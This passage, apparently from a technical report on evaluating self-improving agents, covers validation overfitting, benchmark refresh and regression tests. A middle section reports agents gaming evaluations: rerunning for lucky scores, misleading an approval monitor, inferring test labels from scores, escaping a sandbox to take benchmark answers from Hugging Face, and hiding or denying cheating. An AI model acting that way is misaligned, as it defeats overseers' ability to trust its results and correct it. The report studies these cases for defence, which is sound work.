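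Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, had agents improve programs that predict the properties of molecules, often from small data sets. The agents never had access to the test answers. On one collection of 22 prediction tasks, changes to the model improved validation results by 4.1% over the starting program but test results by only 0.3%. Ning and colleagues attribute this gap to choosing the best of many attempts on small validation sets. But on a collection of four other tasks, model changes improved test results by 4.2%, so gains made with a small validation set can carry over to the test.

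A smaller validation set can even help if the number of trials is limited. *RoboPhD* (2026) gave each search a budget of 1,500 evaluations. The prompt optimiser GEPA could explore about 7 candidates with 200 validation examples and about 13 with 100. Across GEPA and a second method, the smaller set led to better test scores in all eight comparisons. In searches this short, trying more candidates helped more than the extra noise hurt. The shop's fifty rounds leave more room for a candidate to score well by chance, and an automated search may run for hundreds.

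Some apparent overfitting may also come from unreliable measurement. Earlier research on agents in Kaggle competitions found that choosing the final submission by test score instead of validation score would raise the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because choosing by test score also benefits from luck on the test.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, blame noisy evaluation for much of the rest. In earlier systems, agents reported their own scores, bugs sometimes inflated those scores, and candidates could benefit from a lucky data split. Their system used the same split for every candidate, hid the answers, calculated the scores separately and reserved some data for the final choice. On 30 competitions, its average result improved with a longer search, from better than 81.5% of human entries after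 24 hours to better than 83.1% after 72 hours.

### Task logs and shared style

In the agent experiments where overfitting stayed small, the agents saw only their scores on the validation set. An optimiser that reads the logs of failed selection tasks is more like the agents in the stress test, which could read the validation examples. Even if the optimiser cannot train on the tasks, it can write an instruction for each one.

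The hidden scores in the Kaggle study and in Bertran and colleagues' experiments came from the same source as the visible ones, so they cannot rule out overfitting to style. The reproduction test has the same weakness, because a habit of style can be described in very few words. For example, "Take the order number from the first message" easily fits into 32 tokens, so a fresh agent would reproduce the gain from that habit too.

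In the rebuilt ImageNet sets, a different rule for selecting images changed average accuracy by 14 points, far more than reuse of the test set seems to have changed it. Roelofs and colleagues likewise suggest that differences between test data and later data may be a more urgent problem than reuse.

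## Recorded cases of agents reaching the test material

Bertran and colleagues found that research agents overfitted very little when they could not open their validation data, but soon trained on it when they could. Protection against overfitting therefore depends on keeping the data hidden. Records from 2025 and 2026 show that a rule against looking is not enough to keep it hidden, and that agents sometimes reach test material without trying to cheat.

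### Cheating attempts under written rules

Claude Opus 4.8 agents searched for ways to correct unwanted behaviour in small models. Their written briefing forbade any use of benchmark data and allowed one submission per round. Chen and colleagues later ran a monitoring program over the records of all 1,601 proposals and confirmed cheating attempts in 39 (2.4%).

| Kind of attempt | Proposals |
|---|---|
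| Submitting an unchanged model again in the hope of a luckier score | 26 |
| Building training data that imitated a benchmark | 10 |
| Misleading the program that approved proposals | 8 |

Some proposals belong in more than one row. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None became a reported result.

Most of these attempts were reruns, which did not involve the test material. A rerun deliberately exploits the winner's curse, and it works just as well when the test is perfectly sealed. The other two kinds come closer to contamination and account for between 13 and 18 proposals, or about 1%. In some of these, the agent planned in its written reasoning how to make forbidden data look generic to the reviewer, so it evidently knew the rule. The monitor also looked for attempts to read the hidden benchmark, but the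 reported kinds do not include any.

The monitor divided each record into parts, rated each part from 1 to 5 for suspicion, and kept the highest rating. A rating of 4 meant a clear attempt, even if it was blocked. An agent that considered a shortcut and then rejected it got a 3, which did not count. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed every flagged record in full.

### Scores that revealed the answers

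*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) had fewer barriers. Its agents looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker model's labels. All the correct labels were removed from the agents' working environment, but the agents could send predictions to a remote server for scoring as often as they liked. They used the scores to work out the labels of a few test examples they were unsure about, which is a small, real version of the leaderboard attack.

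Agents also trained models with many random seeds, picked the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation. On the mathematics and programming tasks, they found answers without using the weaker model. One noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and another ran the code it was supposed to judge. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

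A limit on submissions helped only when it was extremely tight, about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others.

Returning only promotion decisions would have revealed far less about individual labels than exact scores did, but it would not have stopped the shortcuts in mathematics and programming, which relied on patterns in the data. Some of those shortcuts also worked on the separate, harder problems that Wen and colleagues had set aside to test generalisation. The researchers therefore recommend a final test on entirely new data sets.

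### A task description left within reach

In *RSI-Opt*, Lu, Sun and Lin (2026) used one agent to adjust the training of neural networks during each run. Between runs, a second agent, the meta-agent, rewrote the first one's instructions and code library. Three training tasks guided the search, and six others were reserved for the final test. In the first generation, before the researchers had restricted access to files, a meta-agent read the description of one of the six reserved tasks.

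The meta-agent was reading example files, and one of them described a reserved task. This looks more like ordinary browsing than cheating. Lu and colleagues barred the version the meta-agent produced, and that version's one descendant, from all further selection. They also hid the example files and other runs. Later meta-agents still looked in the hidden folders but found only their own files.

To look for other leaks, Lu and colleagues searched 548 transcripts, containing almost 20,000 tool calls, for cases where an agent accessed files outside its own workspace. They flagged 13 calls, and a review found no other direct read of reserved material. However, meta-agents could read summaries of versions from other branches of the search, so the information may have spread before the exclusion or through summaries that remained visible. Lu and colleagues have no evidence that it did but cannot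 rule it out. The final agent beat the baseline on the exposed task with all three models they tried, but that result deserves a little less weight than the results on the other five tasks.

### Cheating in government evaluations

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, reported on a search of past evaluation records. The table shows the share of each benchmark's records in which an agent solved the task by cheating. The figures are lower bounds.

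| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of records |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up a later, repaired version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (software flaws) | Caused the required effect without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

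The first two rows show contamination, and in the other two, agents exploited gaps in the scoring. CAISI also reported that agents had found a Cybench answer that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. Refreshing the tasks would not prevent such leaks, because an agent can find an answer during the test even if the task is newer than the model.

Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess an answer on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents edited the tests, which had no effect because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading.

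Even when agents rarely reach the test material, the effect on the score can be large. According to NIST's *Background* to this work, Scale AI found that models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked their access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks.

Not all of the CAISI cases show agents breaking rules. The Cybench instructions, for example, did not forbid looking up answers online. CAISI counts such cases because the score is misleading whether or not the agent knew it was doing something wrong.

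*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, provides better evidence about rules. It defines cheating as going outside the scope of a task or doing something the rules forbid. Every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time in hacking evaluations. In one case, a mistake in the set-up had made the task impossible, and the model's persistent attempts to get into AISI's evaluation system set off a security alert.

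In the most serious known case, also from July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in a hacking evaluation had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face to obtain the benchmark's answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test. An expert quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) thought the environment was neither well isolated nor well monitored.

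### Layers of separation

Chen and colleagues' August 2026 study had four main barriers between the agents and the hidden benchmark, and each has a different weakness.

The first is a separate evaluator, a program outside the agent's control that tests the trained model the agent hands over. It returns an overall score, a result for each benchmark used in the search, and a pass or fail for general ability. Because the agent does not submit answers to individual questions, inferring labels is much harder than it was in April. The evaluator does not prevent an agent from getting a better score by luck on a rerun.

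The operating system provides the second barrier. The hidden data belong to a user account that only the evaluator can access, so an agent cannot open the files directly. A similar restriction from the start would have prevented the leak in RSI-Opt. But it protects only that copy of the data, and most of the hidden benchmarks come from published data sets that the agents could search for on the web.

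Code review is meant to catch agents that use test data. Before training, each agent describes its method in a short paper. One monitor reads the code and rejects it if it uses benchmark data or answers from a stronger model. Another checks that the code matches the description. The evaluator does not score code that has not passed review, and any later edit requires a new approval. The review stops open use of test data, but it is hard to define when training data resemble a benchmark too closely, and eight proposals contained attempts to mislead the reviewer. The code monitor also runs on the same model as the agents, so it may miss the same problems they do.

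The fourth barrier is the briefing, which names the benchmarks used in the search but not the hidden one. Chen and colleagues write in their main text that the briefing never mentions the hidden benchmark, although their template includes a note that one exists. An agent that doesn't know the benchmark's name cannot easily tailor its method to it. The agent might still guess which benchmark it is, because each kind of unwanted behaviour has a limited number of well-known benchmarks and the agents start by surveying the literature.

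None of these barriers applies to the researchers. Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test on larger models and in the behavioural audit. They acknowledge that this made the benchmark a selection set for those later tests.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends similar barriers, along with clearer rules and extra scoring checks hidden from the agent. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations entirely offline. For hacking evaluations, it allows software installation and access to approved sites, because a complete block would also prevent legitimate work.

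### Reading the agent's reasoning

The monitor in the August study read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. The reasoning makes some attempts much easier to recognise, since a rerun, judged by the action alone, might be an honest check of a noisy score. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

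*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a revised version of the August paper, adds that its agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring or overfit the hidden data. The paper suggests training research agents so that their reasoning and outputs show more reliably what they are doing.

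AISI's results suggest that reading a model's reasoning for signs of cheating is already unreliable for some models. The models often did not discuss their cheating in their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action. Other models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Asking the models afterwards did not help much, because they did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

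Lu and colleagues' search for file paths would flag a forbidden read whatever the agent wrote about its motives, but only if the read went through a tool that keeps a log. Their agents also wrote code that ran inside the training program, and the logs did not record everything that code could access.

In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three models rate each record against a list of known ways to cheat, and the system averages their ratings. CAISI gives its reviewers the correct solution to compare with the agent's work, which helps expose an unintended solution even when the agent's reasoning looks innocent. People then checked every successful case that CAISI reported.

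### Why the counts give no true rate

The 39 attempts are only those that Chen and colleagues detected. If their monitor caught 80% of all attempts, the true number would be about 49, or 3% of proposals. If it caught only 20%, the number would be 195, or 12%. Nobody knows which estimate is closer. AISI tested its own monitor on cheating that people had already found, but that is weak evidence of how well it catches cheating that people also tend to miss.

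The published rates are also hard to compare because the models, tasks and rules differ. Chen and colleagues count all attempts, including blocked ones, while CAISI's table includes only successes. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, but NIST describes work by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more.

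Researchers created impossible versions of common benchmark tasks, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases. This method depends less on a monitor and gives a clearer count of successful cheating, but the rate may be higher than on ordinary tasks, where an agent can also succeed honestly.

Even a low rate of cheating can matter when a search keeps the highest-scoring method. The August agents tested roughly 150 methods for each kind of unwanted behaviour. If each method had a 1% chance of cheating successfully, and every successful cheat outscored every honest method, a cheating method would win 78% of the time. Developers should therefore examine the winning method more closely than a random sample of the others.

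The shop could add a few impossible tasks to its hidden set and leave them out of the score. In one, the answer file might require a refund to a card that appears nowhere in the customer's request or the shop's records. An agent that refunds that card has almost certainly seen the answer file. If no agent does, the file may still have leaked, because an agent may read it and ignore an answer that makes no sense.

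## Measurements from test sets that are regularly replaced

A model cannot have memorised a task that did not exist when its training ended. Several public benchmarks therefore add new tasks every month or every few months. Their records show what it takes to refresh a test set and how scores change when new tasks replace old ones. Most of these benchmarks compare models, so they give only indirect evidence about an agent that improves itself against its own selection set.

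### How a renewed benchmark works

Many coding benchmarks take their tasks from GitHub, where developers report problems in open-source software and submit code changes that fix them. SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark from Microsoft, collects such tasks automatically. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the main steps.

1. A program collects recent problem reports, together with the code changes that fixed them.
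2. A language model discards reports that are too unclear to work from.
3. An agent installs the software in the state it was in just before the fix and works out how to run its tests.
4. The pipeline runs the tests with and without the developers' fix. It keeps the task only if at least one test fails without the fix and passes with it.
5. The maintainers publish the task with its date. Testers can then pick tasks that are newer than a model's training data, and move on to a later period once newer models may have trained on them.

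Most candidates do not survive these checks.

| Stage | Python, July–August 2025 | Six other languages, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports collected | 1,200 | 8,100 |
| Clear enough to work from | 693 | 3,320 |
| Software installed | 528 | 2,698 |
| Test results readable by a program | – | 2,418 |
| A test that the fix turns from fail to pass | 100 | 1,077 |

The yield was 8% for Python and 13% for the other languages. Li and colleagues think most losses at the last stage occur because many code changes lack a suitable test. Model fees averaged about $1.70 per installation attempt, or roughly $5 per finished task in the six languages. At the same yields, the shop would need to screen between 750 and 1,200 customer requests to get 100 tasks. Customer requests also do not come with ready-made tests.

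In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) built a larger pipeline to produce training tasks. They kept a candidate only if three runs gave the same results and three language models all judged its description adequate. Of about 580,000 candidates, 32,079 (5.5%) became finished tasks.

The SWE-rebench leaderboard (2026), which uses the same kind of task, disables web search for Claude Code and Codex because agents could look up the published fixes during a test. Tasks can also be compromised before they are first used. Microsoft added results for Claude 4.5 to its *SWE-bench-Live* page in December 2025 and warned that the model might have seen the answers, because its knowledge extended to July of that year.

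### Refresh intervals and batch sizes

SWE-bench-Live's maintainers announced in September 2025 that they would add 50 Python tasks a month, but most of the later growth was in other languages. The 1,077 tasks in the table come from six months of code changes between July 2025 and August 2026. SWE-rebench had accumulated 860 Python tasks in monthly batches by June 2026 (Andriushchenko, 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*). AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that SWE-rebench's update for March to May 2026 contained 110 tasks and began a switch from monthly updates to larger batches.

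LiveCodeBench takes its problems from programming contests and records each one's contest date, so testers can leave out problems from before a model's training cutoff (systems-analysis.ru, *LiveCodeBench*). LiveBench also adds new problems continuously (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarks as Software*).

Larger batches make sense because a month of new tasks is a small sample. SWE-rebench's batch for February 2026 had 57 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, with a reported standard error of 0.66 points, which covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. The choice of tasks adds a standard error of about 6 points, and eleven other systems scored within 6 points of the leader. Because all the systems attempted the same tasks, the ranking is more reliable than the individual scores, but a change of a few points from one month to the next means very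 little.

### Do scores fall on new tasks?

Scores often fall sharply on new tasks, though contamination isn't necessarily the cause. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) ran one agent, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under identical settings on two benchmarks. It solved 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 older tasks that software engineers had checked, but only 19.25% of the newer SWE-bench-Live. The researchers suspected that agents had overfitted to the older benchmark.

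Their own breakdowns only weakly support this explanation. The agent solved 22.96% of 216 new tasks from software projects that SWE-bench also uses, and 18.89% of 1,103 tasks from other projects. They read this as a sign of overfitting to the familiar projects, but the 4-point difference is only 1.3 standard errors and, even if real, would explain only a small part of the 24-point drop. The success rate also showed no clear trend between early 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so it could have trained on many of the earlier fixes but not on the latest ones. If memorised fixes had raised its score much, its success rate should have been lower on the latest tasks.

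A simpler explanation is that the new tasks were harder or less fair. Engineers had removed unclear and unsolvable tasks from SWE-bench Verified, while a program collected the tasks in SWE-bench-Live. SWE-rebench warns that its scores may be lower for this reason.

One way to allow for difficulty is to compare only tasks that are about equally hard. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) does this for 40 tasks in which agents try to rediscover published scientific findings. The table shows average scores on findings from before and after each model's training cutoff.

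| Model | Difficulty | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 64.6 | 42.1 |
| o4-mini | Medium | 28.7 | 33.7 |
| o4-mini | Hard | 12.2 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5 | Easy | 61.8 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 38.6 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 18.2 | 22.5 |

The models did clearly better on older findings in two comparisons and worse in three, so there is no consistent advantage. But each model had only 40 tasks, spread over six groups, so the comparisons could easily miss an effect of several points.

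A rebuilt twin, a set of new items made to match an old test as closely as possible, is a better control. Recht and colleagues built one for ImageNet, and two papers from 2024 did the same for language-model tests. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* introduced GSM1k, a twin of a public set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time lost very little. *Benchmark Inflation* built a retroactive hold-out for part of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and found that some scores on the original were up to 16 points too high. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies, but the results show that contamination can affect models to very different degrees, so subtracting a fixed number of points from every score would not correct for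 it.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

By 2026 there was direct evidence that leading models had memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified, an old benchmark that OpenAI had helped to create. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for dropping it.

First, many of the remaining tasks were unfair. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In some, the tests required a detail that the description never mentioned. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution fails if it gives the function another name. In others, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

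*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) estimates that about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set, are flawed. If passing any of these requires inside knowledge, an agent without it could score at most about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, which left little room to measure further improvement.

Second, models had seen the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) reproduced some of the original fixes or task descriptions in detail. The Gemini model did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5 had been given the correct fix and could have revealed it in its questions, so OpenAI checked the strongest examples for such hints.

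The two problems make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can also reproduce the unstated details that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning referred to the later software version that introduced it. These 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. That figure is only a rough indication of how much contamination added to the score, because some of the solutions may have been good guesses and memorization may also have helped with other tasks.

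OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found much less memorisation. It withdrew that advice on July 8, 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, 2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks, in which a review assisted by AI agents found 200 broken tasks and engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. The best pass rate was 80.3%, so by that estimate at least 10 points came from broken tasks. Agents can pass broken tasks because some of the tests accept incomplete solutions, and because an agent can sometimes guess an unstated requirement.

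Newer tasks had reduced the contamination but repeated the other flaw, because both benchmarks rely on tests that developers wrote to check one particular code change. OpenAI now calls for tasks that experienced developers write specifically for evaluation. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which takes this approach, compared every new task with 499,647 records from 93 public data sets and found no duplicates. It also monitors the original software projects for published changes that overlap with a solution.

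### Keeping old and new scores comparable

The same model can score very differently when the tasks change. SWE-rebench scored two versions of the Kimi model in both January and February 2026.

| Model | January 2026 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% |

Besides using new tasks, the maintainers had removed an 80-step limit and the worked demonstrations in the prompt. For some tasks, they also began telling agents the names of the functions that the tests call. Nobody can tell from these scores how much each change contributed. Anyone who compared one model's January score with another's February score would have mistaken the effect of the new conditions for progress. Comparisons within a single month are safer, but 63 of the 97 entries on the February leaderboard, including Claude Opus 4.5, have no score.

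The most direct solution is to run an old agent on the new tasks. Suppose the shop replaces its 100 selection tasks after a year and the current agent's score falls from 82% to 71%. The developers then run last year's version, from before the search began, on the new tasks too.

| | Old 100 tasks | New 100 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's version | 70% | 62% | −8 points |
| Current version | 82% | 71% | −11 points |
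| Gain | 12 points | 9 points | −3 points |

Last year's version lost 8 points even though it had never adapted to the old tasks, so most of the current version's drop probably comes from harder tasks. The remaining 3 points are an estimate of the optimism gap. They could easily be due to chance, because the standard error of this estimate is about 6 points if the two versions get different results on 20 tasks in each set.

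The estimate also assumes that harder tasks lower both versions' scores by the same number of points. If the new tasks instead reduce both versions' odds of success by the same factor, the current version should have scored 76%, and the optimism gap would be 5 points. The comparison doesn't detect contamination that raised both versions' scores on the old tasks. The shop never published its tasks, but developers who use a public benchmark would need to compare against a model from before its release.

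Providers withdraw old models, so developers can't always rerun them. They can prepare for this by using anchor tasks, which stay the same from one version of the test set to the next. SWE-bench-Live has frozen two parts of its data for this purpose, which also limits the cost of testing. But newer models may have trained on frozen tasks. For example, the smaller "lite" set contains problems from October 2024 to March 2025, all of which may be in the training data of a model from 2026.

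In an improvement loop, anchor tasks should also be ones that the search has never used. If the shop carried over 30 of its old selection tasks, their scores would still reflect a year of adaptive overfitting. Thirty tasks are also too few to link the sets precisely, because a score of 70% on them has a standard error of about 8 points.

A task can stop working even if nobody edits it. Microsoft reports that this happens to some SWE-bench-Live tasks over time, and recommends running the reference solution three times to find the broken ones. Testers may then calculate the success rate from the tasks that still work on their own machines, so two published scores may cover different tasks.

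Buchanan and colleagues measured how much such defects matter on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks. They found problems in 28 tasks, although people and language models had checked the benchmark before its release. In 43% of these 28, outside resources such as software packages or websites had changed. Wang and colleagues used the repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, to test harness evolution.

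Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on both versions. The order of the agents was almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. On average, an agent's new score was 1.04 times its old score plus 2.1 points, so an agent that scored 60% on the old version would be expected to score about 64.5% on the new one. This formula is useful for rough conversions but can mislead when two agents have similar scores. For example, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 scored over 7 points more than the formula predicts and moved up three places.

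The time limit can affect scores even more than the repairs do. When Buchanan and colleagues gave agents more time, a 20-point difference between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 disappeared. A team that changes its tasks and its time limit in the same week therefore has to rerun the old tasks under the new limit.

### When agents solve nearly every task

Agents can saturate even a very hard test set in little more than a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. When its most difficult tier appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, although the benchmark's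 broken tasks make that gain harder to interpret.

If the shop's agent solved 95 of its 100 tasks, a better version could solve at most five that the current one fails, too few even for PACE, which needs eight such wins. Fresh tasks from the same source would not help if they were no harder. The shop would need to collect harder requests, which would lower the score even if the agent had not changed. It would then have to run both the old and new versions on the harder set to tell whether a later change was an improvement. Many sources still leave room for improvement. On SWE-bench-Live's newer tasks, the best model in Li and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.5, solved an average of 35.8%.

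Defects can make a benchmark look saturated too early. When progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed at around 80%, OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the tasks. Auditing the tasks that agents still fail is therefore worthwhile before replacing the whole set, because some may need only a repair.

### Rotation inside an improvement loop

Public benchmarks cannot show whether rotating the selection set makes a self-improving agent better. That would take an experiment that runs the same optimiser from the same starting agent and with the same budget, once with a fixed set and once with a rotating set, then tests both resulting agents on a sealed set. No such experiment seems to have been published. The closest results, from *A-RSI* and from Xu and colleagues' Combat game, concern the tasks an agent trains on, not the tasks used to decide which changes to keep.

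*Teaching Agents to Improve Themselves*, a blog post from March 2026, gives one developer's anecdotal account of a coding agent that improved a system for finding security flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The developer used six past audit contests, three for development and three for testing, and rotated them each cycle. The main score, which accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms, rose from 66% to 81% overnight.

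At one point, the coding agent wrote prompts that contained hints about known flaws. The system then scored 99.3% on the development contests but only 52.1% on the others, and the loop rejected the change because the gap exceeded its 15-point limit. Testing on separate contests exposed the problem, but a fixed division of the contests would have exposed it just as well.

The post's figures are also inconsistent. According to the text, the gap between development and test scores fell from 33 points to 18, which is still above the loop's limit. The data behind the chart show a gap of 2.4 points at the start and 7.9 at the end, with the test score rising from 64.0% to 75.8%. The experiment also had no comparison run with a fixed split. If the two groups of three contests simply swap roles, every contest has been used for development after two cycles, so later test scores don't come from contests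 that are new to the optimiser.

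## Case reports of turning real failures into tests

A team that wants to keep replacing its test tasks can build some of the new ones from the mistakes its agent makes each week. These tests involve current customers, products and policies, unlike a set written last year. But developers also want the optimiser to learn from the same mistakes, and a test built from a failure no longer gives an independent measurement once the optimiser has learned from that failure.

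### From a complaint to a working test

A customer pays for an order with €30 from a gift card and €50 from a bank card, then returns everything. The shop's policy is to send each amount back to the card it came from, but the agent refunds all €80 to the gift card, and the customer complains. To turn this failure into a test, the shop has to detect it, remove personal data, group duplicates, rebuild the starting state, write a check, assign the case to a set and eventually retire the case.

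Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends looking for failures in the bug tracker and the support queue, starting with those that affect users most. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unexpected failures from the way users respond. In the shop, such a model might flag a conversation in which a customer writes "no, the other card" and then gives up without complaining.

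The shop then replaces the customer's name, address and card numbers with invented ones. The replacements must preserve whatever caused the failure, here two payment methods and the right amounts. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) worked only from anonymised summaries of consenting users' conversations. A programmer then built a new scenario of the same kind around an open-source project. This is safer for users, but a test rebuilt from a summary may lack the detail that made the agent fail.

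Forty complaints about split payments may have a single cause. The shop needs only a few of them as tests, but it should record which group every complaint belongs to. Podivilov and colleagues grouped their summaries automatically by features such as task type and programming language. This finds common kinds of request, but similar requests can fail for different reasons, so someone has to read the logs to group failures by cause.

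To rebuild the starting state, the shop restores the order records from just before the agent acted, along with the returns policy and the tools the agent had. It also sets the date to the day of the failure, because otherwise the return period will have expired when the test runs next year. Each attempt needs a fresh copy of this state. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the history left by earlier attempts. Leftover data can also cause false failures. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) found that orders from one run of its test suite survived into the next and made unrelated tests fail.

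The check must fail on the old behaviour and pass on the correct one. Developers can confirm that it passes correct behaviour by running it on a reference solution, in this case a refund of €30 to the gift card and €50 to the bank card. They should run the old agent several times, because if it already handles split payments correctly half the time, a change that fixes nothing would pass a single attempt half the time. They also need a companion case where a full refund to the gift card is correct, such as an order paid entirely with that card. Otherwise the agent could pass by never refunding the full amount to a gift card.

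### How many failures become usable tests

*From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate of how many candidates survive such checks. The study started with 522 pairs of code changes from 11 Python projects. In each pair, one change had apparently introduced a fault and a later one had repaired it.

EReg-Factory uses agents to move the tests from the repair back to the faulty version and to set up the software for each version. The agents may not edit the program itself or change what the tests expect. A separate program then reruns the tests on both versions in fresh environments. Finally, a language model checks whether the test failed because of the fault or for some other reason, such as an incompatible package.

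Only 172 of the 522 candidates (33%) passed. An example from the monitoring software Checkmk shows why running the tests on both the faulty and repaired versions matters. The repair came with five relevant test cases, but four also passed on the faulty version, so only the fifth could reveal that the fault had returned.

The yield is higher than the 8% to 13% for SWE-bench-Live, partly because people had already screened the 522 candidates by hand. The shop's yield would probably be lower, since its complaints do not come with a developer's fix and tests. Even with a yield of one-third, 12 distinct causes a month would produce only about 48 tests a year, which is enough for a useful regression suite but far too few to refresh the selection set regularly.

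### Which set a case may join

What has already happened to a case determines where it may go.

| History of the case | Regression test | Selection set | Sealed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The optimiser has had no contact with it or a near-copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its score helped decide which changes to keep | Yes | Yes | No |
| The optimiser has read it, its log or a near-copy | Yes | No | No |

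A case can move down this table but never back up. Indirect contact counts too, such as when a developer reads the complaint and edits the prompt. Once the gift-card failure has led to a new instruction, passing that test shows that the repair works on that case. This is worth checking before every release, but it is little evidence of how the agent handles other requests. The shop should therefore reject any candidate that fails a regression test, but leave these tests out of the score that ranks candidates.

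The rule applies to near-copies because failures cluster. Suppose the shop tosses a coin to assign each complaint to the development set or the sealed set. If three complaints share a cause, any one that lands in the sealed set has a 75% chance of having a near-copy in the development set. With five complaints, the chance is 94%. The sealed score would then mostly measure whether the agent can repeat repairs it has already learned. To avoid this, the shop has to put all complaints that share a cause in the same set.

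Cases from one customer also belong together, because they may share an order history or an unusual account setting. Splitting the cases by date best matches the shop's claim about next month's customers. *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), for example, developed its list of failure types on records from January to March 2025 and tested its method on records from April to June. A date split is not enough, however, if the same fault causes complaints in both periods. The shop can report the later complaints about that fault separately, since they show whether a repair works for new customers. The remaining later cases show how the agent handles problems it has not studied.

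If the shop seals the gift-card fault away from everyone who could repair it, customers will keep getting the wrong refund. If it seals only harmless failures, the sealed set will not represent the serious ones. A compromise is to repair urgent faults at once and seal the rest for a fixed period, such as a month. The shop then tests the agent on the sealed cases, releases them to the optimiser and seals newer ones. It should also seal a random sample of ordinary requests, because a set made only of failures gives a biased picture of performance.

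Cases in the development set also need care. The developers of goose, an open-source coding agent, let the agent compare failed and successful attempts at benchmark tasks, but a person then looks across several failures and decides on the general lesson. According to *Self-improving agents still need humans* (2026), the agent might otherwise write one set of instructions per task. One such lesson was that goose kept exploring after finding an answer because it did not know how many turns it had used.

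### Faults that existing tests missed

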